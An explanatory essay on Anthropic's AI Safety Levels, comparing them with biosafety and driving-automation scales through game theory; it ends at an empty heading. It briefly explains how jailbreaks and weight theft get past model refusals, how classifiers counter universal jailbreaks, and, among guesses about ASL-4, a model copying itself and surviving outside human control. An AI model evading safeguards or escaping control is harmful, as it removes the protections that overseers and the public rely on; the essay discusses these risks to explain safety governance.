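# Named AI safety levels as a shared vocabulary for developers, regulators and the public

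## What is an AI safety level?

An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered label that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, uses to grade the protections around its AI systems. Anthropic introduced the levels in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which is a safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic (2023) described a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. The company first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

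Other developers have frameworks too. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades capabilities up to "high" and "critical", and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "Critical Capability Levels".

A label like ASL-3 can help people outside the companies only if they know what the number measures. They could take it to describe what a model can do, which safeguards surround it, or how much danger remains with those safeguards in place.

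### If-then commitments

The labels are based on a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes it in the Carnegie Endowment primer: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them.

Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if" is met when the model could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" limits both deployment and storage. The developer may deploy the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such coaching from it. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers a model learns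 in training and needs in order to run. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy or even keep the model.

The storage condition exists because a model's refusals can be bypassed or removed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get around this training with "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that lead a model to comply anyway. Even if someone prevented jailbreaks, a thief who had the weights could train the refusals away.

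Part of the appeal is political. Someone who expects dangerous AI next year and someone who doubts it will ever arrive can both agree to the same conditional commitment, because the doubter expects it to require little beyond testing.

The "if" is hard to establish. The ideal experiment would give novices some equipment and a model and ask them to build and release a real weapon, which nobody can do. Testers therefore use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the dangerous capability. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model has the capability, because making a weapon takes much more than answering questions.

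Anthropic calls the "if" a capability threshold and the "then" its required safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, requires the company to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it can show that the model falls sufficiently short. The safeguards can therefore apply before anyone has established that the model has the dangerous capability.

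### The ladder of September 2023

Anthropic modeled its levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. For each level, the original policy described a kind of model and set measures for storing and releasing it. Each level added to the measures of the one below.

| Level | What the model can do | Measures for storing it | Measures for releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
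| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic (a language model from 2018, a chess program) | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Common practice in 2023, such as usage rules and training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that makes theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Intensive attack testing by experts, automated detection of misuse, maximum response times for jailbreaks |
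| ASL-4 | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |
| ASL-5 and up | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |

Anthropic put its own model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2 and thought the same was likely true of its competitors' best models.

Whether a model reached ASL-3 depended on what it was capable of, even if it had learned to refuse dangerous requests. A model qualified if it already had the dangerous ability, or could gain it through extra training and tooling worth less than 1% of the original training cost. For autonomy, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, such as writing a simple worm that spreads across poorly secured machines. A model met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries.

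The misuse criterion compared a model with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks, so a model's level depended partly on circumstances outside the model. Anthropic noted that a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defenses against biological or cyber attacks improved. It excluded rival AI systems from the baseline, reasoning that another company's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable.

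Under the scheme, Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. To notice this in time, it planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted to include improvements in training methods). It tried to design the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which stronger safeguards would be needed.

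Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined in 2023 because they would cover systems nobody had built, and it expected that any definitions it wrote then would not last. The highest biosafety levels, by contrast, cover pathogens that already exist. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to define each later level before it first trained a model at the level below.

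It did offer some guesses about ASL-4, which might begin when AI became the main danger in an important field of national security, such as cyberattacks, or when a model could copy itself and survive in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Protecting such a model would mean making theft prohibitively costly even for states.

This was a reasonable way to write an engineering policy, but it made the levels less useful as a vocabulary, because nobody could say how far ASL-3 was from the top of the scale. When Anthropic (2026) looked back on the policy that February, it described the higher levels as still largely undefined.

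### Capability, safeguards and remaining risk

The label had two meanings from the day Anthropic launched it. In a footnote to the policy, the company wrote that "ASL-N" primarily meant a set of safety measures, but that it was "colloquially useful" to call a model ASL-N if its abilities merited those measures. The accompanying announcement (Anthropic, 2023) led with the colloquial sense, introducing every level as a kind of system. By contrast, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the AI governance research group GovAI, treats the levels as names for the required mitigations.

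In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using the levels to classify models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, the levels refer only to protections it maintains for existing models.

Neither meaning refers to the danger that remains once the safeguards are working. A listener could easily think a level measures that danger, and the 2025 policy made this misreading more likely by describing the standards as corresponding to "a particular level of risk".

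If ASL-3 grades a model's abilities, an ASL-3 model is more dangerous than an ASL-2 model, but if it grades safeguards, the ASL-3 model is better protected. Whether the public is safer with one or the other depends on whether the safeguards have kept up with the abilities, and nobody can tell that from the number alone.

Anthropic's more recent documents treat a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk as separate questions. One of its 2026 Risk Reports, which are public assessments of the overall risk from its models, has a separate section on the risks from models under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 separates the questions more clearly. The company treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, lists the safeguards, and then rates the remaining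 catastrophic risk in this category as "low, but still not negligible".

Fable and Mythos also show that capability and safeguards can vary separately. They have identical weights, but Fable, the version for general release, has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Anthropic relaxes in Mythos for vetted users. A single grade for "the model" could not reflect both their shared capability and their different safeguards.

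### The two halves of the ASL-3 Standard

By May 2025 the ASL-3 Standard consisted of a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard, which deal with different attackers.

The Deployment Standard covers misuse by people who have access to the model. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, describes a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make, or obtain, and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To meet the standard, Anthropic has to map the ways an attacker might misuse the model and build several layers of defense. It also has to show through red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers) that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and that it can find and fix weaknesses quickly.

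For Claude Opus 4, this mainly meant classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor what users type and what the model writes, and block a narrow class of harmful content. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, the most worrying of which it describes as techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. The concern was that someone could use the model as an adviser throughout a long project. The classifiers were not aimed at tricks that work once or at commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

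The Security Standard concerns people who might steal the weights and so bypass the classifiers. Anthropic required it to withstand hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded state programs that target it specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. It excluded the outside groups because it expected further testing to confirm that a model at this level would add little to the harm they could already do.

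Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4. Many were standard good practice, such as requiring two people to authorize access to the model's weights. A less common one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, Anthropic hopes this limit will make a theft slow enough to notice before it is complete.

The CBRN-3 threshold requires both the ASL-3 Security Standard and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, but not every threshold requires both. For a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the 2025 policy required the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written case about the risks from misaligned goals, but not the Deployment Standard. "ASL-3" on its own is therefore ambiguous, even to someone who knows that it refers to safeguards.

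### Reading one sentence

If told in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 was "deployed under the ASL-3 Standard", a reader who knew Anthropic's policy could infer that the company had put both halves of the standard in place and had determined that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. The reader would also know that the policy required Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, to decide that the measures were good enough.

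A reader could not infer from the ASL-3 label that Claude Opus 4 was capable of helping a novice build a weapon. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. It applied them as a precaution and said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model fell short of the threshold. The uncertainty remained in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies had not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

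The deployment measures for Claude Opus 4 covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2025 policy included no threshold for cyberattacks, only a commitment to keep assessing the risk, so a model could have become much better at hacking without any change in its safety level.

The sentence also leaves open whether every conversation has the same protection. The policy allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls gave equivalent assurance. There can also be gaps in protection, such as the one The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which lasted eleven months from May 2025.

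An AI safety level also doesn't give a failure rate. The 2025 policy set no pass mark for red-teaming, in either hours of testing or successful attacks, because Anthropic thought the right bar would depend on how well it could monitor the system and respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks after release. Readers would have had to look in its longer reports for how likely a determined novice was to get past the safeguards.

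## What would a label have to do to work as a shared vocabulary?

Any short label leaves out most of what a developer puts in its longer reports. It can still be useful if it helps people act together when they don't fully trust each other. Economists, philosophers and sociologists have worked out in some detail when a word or sign can do this, mostly using examples from outside AI.

### Settling on the same point

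A focal point is an option that people converge on because each expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In one informal experiment, he asked people in Connecticut where and when they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't agree on it beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

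Grand Central works as a meeting place because it stands out and each person can guess that the other has noticed this too, even if it isn't convenient. Being the only one of its kind also helps. When Schelling gave people a map with many houses and one crossroads, they went to the crossroads, but when the map had many crossroads and one house, most went to the house. If every AI developer has its own "level 3", people who use the label can't count on each other to have the same level in mind.

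Schelling also argued that people converge more easily on differences of kind than on differences of degree. Neither side used poison gas in World War II, and the agreement was largely unspoken. "No gas" was a rule both sides could recognize without negotiating, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In the same way, a retreating army can make a stand at a river and expect the enemy to understand that it will retreat no further. A line in the middle of a field has no such advantage. Someone defending a focal point can argue that there is no other obvious place to stop.

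AI developers could use a focal point like this. Models improve gradually, with no obvious moment when a company ought to stop and add protections, and a named level could mark one. But a focal point may be unfair or unwise. In Schelling's games, people often accepted an outcome that put them at a disadvantage because they could see no other that both players would recognize. Companies could likewise settle on a safety level because it is conspicuous, even if its threshold is in the wrong place.

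It isn't enough for everyone to have heard of the label. Philosophers distinguish mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, from common knowledge, which means that everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a barbecue. In the two-diner case, both have sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone messy has wiped their face. Both diners already knew that at least one was messy, and neither moves at the first ring. Each can then reason that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face and wiped at the first ring, so both wipe at the second.

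The cook announced something both diners had already seen, and the announcement still changed what they did. A safety announcement could have a similar effect even if experts at every company already knew the facts privately. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* provides some experimental support for this. Participants chose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a potentially higher one, which they received only if the partner made the same choice. More of them chose to work with a partner when the experimenters broadcast the payoffs over a loudspeaker than when a messenger informed both partners or when each partner found out separately.

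Hearing the same announcement doesn't help much if people understand it differently. According to Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001), common knowledge also depends on a shared system of symbols, through which each person knows how the others understand a message. If one company takes "ASL-3" to describe a dangerous model and another takes it to describe a well-protected one, neither can predict what the other will do on hearing it.

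Perhaps nobody ever has common knowledge in the strict sense, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses doubts about whether people can attain it, and weaker versions that may describe real people better. A safety label would probably work well enough if developers read it the same way and could safely assume that other developers did too.

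### Two developers, two games

Suppose developers A and B must each choose between strong and weak safeguards. They sell to the same customers, who will accept either kind but refuse to deal with two different systems. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B chooses strong | B chooses weak |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses strong | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses weak | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

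Two outcomes are stable. If A and B both have strong safeguards, or both have weak ones, neither gains by switching alone. Both prefer the strong outcome, but A will choose strong safeguards only if it is confident enough that B will too. If A thinks B will do so with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from strong safeguards and 3(1 − p) from weak ones. Strong safeguards are therefore the better choice when p is above 3/7, or about 43%.

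A label can supply that confidence. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make, bind nobody and can't be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give two conditions under which such a statement is highly credible. It should be self-committing, meaning the speaker has a reason to carry it out if the listener believes it. It should also be self-signaling, meaning the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true.

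A's announcement that it will meet ASL-3 satisfies both conditions. Once B believes A and chooses strong safeguards, A does best by choosing them too. If A were secretly planning on weak safeguards, it would not want B to expect strong ones, because the mismatch would leave both with nothing. With the label, A doesn't have to list every measure that B has to match.

In the second game, strong safeguards cost money and time, and a developer that skips them can take customers from one that doesn't.

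| | B chooses strong | B chooses weak |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses strong | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A chooses weak | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B chooses strong safeguards, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by choosing weak ones. If B chooses weak safeguards, A gets 1 by choosing strong ones and 2 by choosing weak ones. A therefore gets one more point from weak safeguards whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose weak safeguards and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had chosen strong ones.

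This is the prisoner's dilemma. A label can solve a coordination problem, but even a better label can't remove the incentive to defect. A's announcement is no longer self-committing, because A will want weak safeguards even if B believes the announcement. It isn't self-signaling either, because A would like B to choose strong safeguards whatever A is planning. Even if B were certain that A would keep its word, B would still choose weak safeguards.

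Changing the payoffs can lead developers to choose strong safeguards. If a regulator fines weak safeguards two points, strong safeguards become better for A whatever B does. When B's safeguards are strong, A gets 3 from strong and 2 from weak. When B's are weak, A gets 1 from strong and 0 from weak. Customers would have the same effect if they paid enough extra for strong safeguards. The regulator might well use a label to state what it will fine, but the developers change their behavior because of the fine.

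Farrell and Rabin point out that people in experiments often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect the other player to, at least when the stakes are moderate. It would be risky to count on companies competing for a large market to do the same.

Many real situations probably lie between the two games. Farrell and Rabin discuss one in which two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, get 9 each if they both hunt stag and 7 each if they both hunt rabbits. If only one of them hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Artemis will want to hunt stag if Calliope does. But even if Artemis hunts rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that this makes a promise to hunt stag worthless. Farrell and Rabin found his argument strong but suspected that talking would still help a good deal.

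With these payoffs, a hunter should go after stag only if she is more than 87.5% sure that the other hunter will too, about twice the confidence required in the first game. A developer is in a similar position if it would match a rival's strong safeguards but would also profit if only the rival were cautious. Its rivals have good reason to ask for evidence as well as an announcement.

Developers may be in a different game at different levels. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 safeguards by itself at reasonable cost. It warned that this might not hold at higher levels, where some protections could be impossible without collective action. If so, developers would most need each other's cooperation at the levels where holding back alone would hurt them most, and a label by itself could do least at those levels.

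Agreeing on the vocabulary is also a coordination game, because each developer might gain from common terms and still prefer its own, which already fit its tests and documents. Farrell's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987) analyzed such situations, including the choice of compatibility standards, and found that when interests conflict even slightly, cheap talk can achieve partial but never complete coordination.

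Being proposed first can help a label become shared. In one of Schelling's games, two players won prizes only if they wrote down the same letter, and each letter was worth a different amount to each player. One player proposed the letter R just before the organizer banned further communication. Of the 17 people who played, 13 wrote R, including 8 of the 9 who heard the proposal rather than made it. Anthropic made the first proposal in AI, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Those two companies took up the if-then structure but chose other names for the levels.

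### What a coarse grade loses and gains

A safety level is a coarse grade, like "pass" on an exam. A company that barely meets the ASL-3 Standard can use the same label as one that far exceeds it, and a company that improves its safeguards within the level gets no visible credit.

Certifiers often deliberately publish less than they know about a product's quality, sometimes only that it passed. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that this can leave the public better informed, because more firms agree to take part. A mediocre firm has little reason to seek certification if the public will learn exactly how mediocre it is. It is more willing to apply for a "pass" that the best firms also receive.

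Suppose, in their model, that firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the burden of applying equals 0.4 on the same scale. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 0.8 apply, and the public can't tell the others apart. If it publishes only whether a firm scored above 0.5, every firm in the top half applies, and the average squared error in the public's estimates falls from about 0.043 to 0.021. A mixed scheme, with a plain pass for middling firms and exact scores for the best, lowers the error to about 0.011. When the burden of applying is very small, exact scores beat a simple pass mark because nearly every firm applies anyway.

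Environmental labels follow this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary labels in OECD countries, and only five used exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels were fine or exact. AI safety levels began as voluntary labels, so their coarseness is unsurprising. If a law requires developers to disclose their results, this argument for coarseness is much weaker.

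The certification model doesn't fit ASLs perfectly. Its certifier is a separate organization that measures quality perfectly and wants to inform the public, whereas Anthropic writes its own standard and decides whether it has met that standard.

The more obvious advantage of a coarse grade is that people can read it quickly and remember it. A legislator can notice a move from ASL-3 to ASL-4 without comparing two long technical reports. But people sometimes learn more from exact figures. A 2005 US law directed the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the exact figures on its mandatory energy labels with stars. After reviewing the evidence and running its own tests, the agency concluded that consumers learned most from exact figures for expected energy costs. Every household understands dollars, but the risk of an AI catastrophe has no equally familiar unit. The case for a simple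 grade is therefore probably stronger for AI, provided that readers can find the details behind it.

Broad categories may also make a claim easier to believe. Farrell and Rabin illustrate a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel with an employee who would like her employer to think her slightly more able than she is. If she could claim any exact score, she would add a little, the employer would subtract a little, and she would add more to compensate. With only a few broad categories, claiming the next one up might land her in a job she couldn't handle, so she tells the truth. A developer choosing among a few safety levels might likewise find even the smallest exaggeration too large to be worthwhile. This works only if the developer has something to lose from a large exaggeration. The more it wants to exaggerate, the fewer categories can be meaningful, and if it wants everyone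 to think its safeguards excellent regardless of the truth, no grading scheme will make its claims informative.

### One label, several kinds of user

People can share a vocabulary without agreeing on why it matters. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, where professional biologists depended on amateur collectors, trappers, a wealthy patron and university administrators. These groups wanted different things and never reached a consensus, but they built a research collection together.

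Part of the explanation was what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects. Each group can adapt a boundary object to its own needs, but it keeps enough in common for everyone to recognize it. The museum's maps of California, for example, all had the same outline, but the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites while the biologists' showed ecological zones.

A safety level could be useful in a similar way. An engineer might treat it as a list of controls to build, a legislator as the point at which a legal duty begins, and an insurer as a reason to charge a different price. They don't need to know everything the others know, but they do need an equivalent of the state's outline, something that stays the same when the label passes from one group to another.

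If "ASL-3" simply means different things to different people, it is ambiguous, and the idea of a boundary object does not excuse that. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, complained that much of the later work on boundary objects concentrated on their flexible meaning, although the original account also concerned how people organize their work around the objects and move between loose and more precise uses.

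At the museum, much of the stability came from standard procedures. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, gave collectors precise instructions for preserving animals and a form for recording details such as where and when they had caught each one. The collectors didn't have to understand evolutionary theory or agree with Grinnell about it. Star and Griesemer describe this as standardizing the "how" of collecting but not the "why". Grinnell also had to keep the rules simple enough that people camping in the wilderness would follow them.

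AI developers who disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe could still run the same test in the same way and report the result on the same form. That might give them more of a common language than using the same level number for different procedures.

### Anthropic's thresholds as a focal point

Anthropic had something like a focal point in mind when it published its first policy in 2023. In February 2026, it said it had seen the capability thresholds as potentially important moments for the whole industry. If a model reached one, for instance by becoming able to help produce a biological weapon from start to finish, Anthropic would first introduce the safeguards itself. It would then use its evidence about the model to urge other companies and governments to act.

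The company thought that some later safeguards, such as making models highly robust against misuse by states, would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped that by then the world would clearly see the danger and governments would coordinate on a response.

In Schelling's terms, the threshold was supposed to settle when to act. Companies and governments could disagree in 2023 about how dangerous AI would become, as long as they could recognize when a model crossed the threshold and expected each other to recognize it too. This could work only if the crossing was conspicuous, like the river on the map, but Anthropic later found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had anticipated.

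Anthropic had other hopes for the policy that depended less on a common understanding of the thresholds. It hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would have incentives to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them. It also hoped that such policies would become industry standards or inform laws. Both outcomes would change the payoffs in the second game, whereas agreement about the risks would mainly change what each company expected of the others.

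Anthropic also wanted the policy to pressure its own staff by making safeguards a condition for training and launching models. That could succeed even if nobody outside the company had heard of ASL-3. Better safeguards at Anthropic are therefore good evidence that the policy was useful, but they don't show that the label works as a shared vocabulary.

### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests for a safety label.

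1. Outsiders can read it. Someone who hears the label should be able to tell whether it grades a model's abilities, its safeguards or the remaining risk, and which dangers it covers. A careful definition in the policy is of little use if most people get a different idea from the number.
2. It means the same across companies. If two developers use the same term, a customer or regulator should be able to draw the same conclusions about both. Different terms can also pass if there is a reliable crosswalk, a table that matches the terms of one framework to those of another.
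3. It keeps its meaning over time. Developers will have to revise their standards as they learn more, so it would be unreasonable to demand that the text never change. But people who learned the label last year should not be misled by it this year, which means that a substantial change calls for a new name or a clearly visible version number.
4. Someone can check it. A person who doesn't profit from a favorable answer should be able to find out whether the developer meets the level, with enough access to discover that it doesn't.
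5. Others base decisions on it. Rivals, customers, insurers or governments should do something differently because of the label. Mentioning it in a speech or a news story doesn't count.

How much each test matters depends on the problem. Developers who only want to match each other can do well with a label they all read the same way, even if nobody inspects them. Outside checks and real consequences become essential when a developer can gain by undercutting its rivals. The tests can also conflict. A standard detailed enough for an inspector to check is harder for the public to read and will probably need revising sooner.

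## What do older numbered scales show about shared labels?

Two older scales have been used long enough to show how well numbered labels meet tests like these. Biosafety levels, on which Anthropic loosely modeled its ASLs, grade laboratories from BSL-1 to BSL-4. The SAE levels grade driving automation from 0 to 5. Governments refer to both scales in their policies, and people regularly misread them.

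### What a biosafety level requires

A biosafety level describes containment, which covers the building, equipment and work practices. Each level adds to the one below. The table follows *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, and *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from ABSA International, a professional association for biosafety.

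| Level | Agents it is meant for | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that don't consistently make healthy adults ill | Lab coats, gloves and eye protection; work on an ordinary bench |
| BSL-2 | Moderate-risk agents that can cause disease if inhaled, swallowed or left on the skin | Limited access; a ventilated safety cabinet for anything that might splash or form a mist |
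| BSL-3 | Agents that may spread through the air and cause potentially lethal disease | All work in cabinets; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows into the lab and not out |
| BSL-4 | Agents that pose a high risk of airborne infection and life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or treatment | A sealed room with airlocks; full-body suits with their own air supply; a shower on the way out |

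The definitions come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), a manual that dates from 1984. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes it with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). More than 200 scientists and other professionals contributed to the current sixth edition. Its editors intend it as advice rather than regulation, though they recognize that some people use it as regulation.

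The biosafety levels have kept their meaning fairly well from one edition to the next, and nobody who had learned them from the fifth edition would have been badly misled about the sixth. ABSA International listed the sixth edition's changes level by level. The additions at BSL-1 included tying back long hair and keeping a safety manual specific to the facility.

### Who inspects the laboratories

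Most of the legal force comes from other rules. An institution that takes NIH money for research on recombinant or synthetic genetic material must follow separate NIH guidelines in all its research of that kind, and GAO found these guidelines very similar to the manual. The strictest rules cover "select agents", which are listed pathogens and toxins considered especially dangerous, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Laboratories that hold them must register with the government, and federal inspectors may inspect them unannounced.

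The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together, had 230 registered organizations at the end of 2024 and carried out 196 inspections that year. It had approved 8,902 people to handle the agents, each after an FBI records check. The program can suspend or revoke a registration, or refer a case to other agencies for possible fines. In 2024 it suspended or revoked no registrations, referred one organization for investigation and notified the FBI of 14 matters.

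The program inspects laboratories, but its authority depends on a list of agents, and a laboratory can be BSL-3 without holding any of them. The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight* reported GAO's 2009 finding that no single US regulator was responsible for biosafety in all high-containment laboratories. GAO also objected in later testimony, *High-Containment Laboratories*, that the program let some agencies oversee their own laboratories.

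Inspection matters because most accidents come from what people do inside the building. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, of which 69.3% involved procedural errors by staff. In 2014 one of the CDC's own BSL-3 laboratories contaminated a mild strain of influenza with the highly dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to another laboratory, which discovered the mistake. Some risk remains even at the top of the scale, as when the SARS virus escaped from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan in 2003.

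### One number in many countries

Many countries use a similar set of levels but disagree about which level a given germ needs. Garbuglia and colleagues give the example of diagnostic tests for Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever, whose virus is in the most dangerous of four risk groups. Sweden, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, among others, recommend BSL-4 for these tests. The United States and South Africa allow them at BSL-3, and Bulgaria, Turkey and Serbia recommend BSL-2.

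These countries could agree on what BSL-3 is and still disagree about when to use it. Similarly, two AI companies could adopt identical ASL-3 safeguards but apply them to models of very different ability.

Countries also disagree about what a level requires. Garbuglia and colleagues found no internationally harmonized certification for BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories, and no universally agreed criteria for building one. Canada and the Philippines renew licenses every year and Australia every three years, while Germany and England grant them permanently. GAO compared the guidance of ten G20 members with ten components of US practice, and found Canada's documents comparable on every component and Japan's on none. The Japanese documents GAO found dealt with narrower groups of agents, such as genetically modified organisms, although officials said research institutes generally consider them for other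 work too. GAO compared only documents, so its results don't show how safe the laboratories are.

Even the number of laboratories at the top grade, BSL-4, is uncertain. Garbuglia and colleagues cite worldwide counts of 110, 69 and 43, from different sources and years. The count of 69 included some laboratories still under construction.

Some laboratories have extended the scale by calling themselves "BSL-3+", meaning BSL-3 with extra safeguards for riskier research. The biosecurity researcher Gregory Koblentz (2023) told a US House committee that there was little national guidance and no international guidance on what the plus sign meant. He added that little or no research had shown the extra safeguards were enough for the added risk. The familiar "BSL-3" makes the undefined "+" seem more credible, and the same can happen with any scale if people its authors don't control can add to it.

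Biosafety levels therefore partly pass the second test. A virologist who moves from Toronto to Berlin will know roughly what a BSL-4 laboratory looks like, but not which work must be done there or who last inspected it.

### The organism and the room

Biosafety has faced a confusion like the one over whether "ASL-3" describes a model or its safeguards, and handles it with two scales. Risk groups, numbered 1 to 4, classify organisms by the harm they cause, how they spread and whether a treatment exists. Biosafety levels, also numbered 1 to 4, classify containment. The two numbers often match but can differ. A risky procedure can require a higher biosafety level than the organism's risk group suggests, and a laboratory that inactivates a sample first may be able to test it at a lower level.

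People confuse the risk groups assigned to organisms with the biosafety levels assigned to laboratories, perhaps inevitably, since both scales run from 1 to 4. Lab Manager, a trade publication, calls the sentence "We work with a Level 3 organism" a category error, and usually a sign that somebody has skipped the risk assessment. A biosafety officer can correct the mistake by pointing to the two separate definitions. Anthropic's original policy had no such separate definitions, because it used one label for both a model's level of risk and the safeguards required.

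### How an engineering scale got into government policy

SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, is a professional body that writes technical standards. In January 2014 it issued J3016, a set of definitions for driving automation. *Automated Driving*, SAE's leaflet about the standard, stated two aims: to simplify communication among engineers and policymakers, and to teach a wider public what role, if any, the driver has while a system is switched on.

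| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The person drives; the car may give warnings or intervene for a moment |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The car helps with either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial automation | The car handles steering and speed; the person watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The car drives under certain conditions; the person must take over when asked |
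| 4 | High automation | The car drives under certain conditions and doesn't need the person to take over |
| 5 | Full automation | The car drives wherever a person could |

The US Department of Transportation adopted SAE's levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016. Which scale to use had been disputed until then, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. Under the policy, each manufacturer uses SAE's definitions to determine its own system's level. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then reviews the result and tells the manufacturer if it disagrees.

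This arrangement is weaker than inspection, since the manufacturer chooses the level and NHTSA gives advice about it. But the manufacturer can't rewrite the definition to fit its car, and someone with no stake in the sale reviews its choice. SAE has revised the standard several times and puts the year and month in each edition's designation, so J3016_201806 and J3016_202104 are easy to tell apart.

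SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines levels by how the person and the car divide the work of driving, not by how safely the car drives. Crash-avoidance features can accompany automation at any level, so a Level 2 car with excellent emergency braking and one with none have the same number.

The steps between levels are also unequal. At Levels 0 to 2 the person has primary responsibility, and from Level 3 the computer is in charge while the system is engaged. The step from 2 to 3 matters far more to a driver than the one from 1 to 2, but the numbers don't show this. SAE later redrew its chart with the levels in blue and green, which Heavy Duty Trucking described as a way to show which technologies need human supervision.

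### What drivers understand

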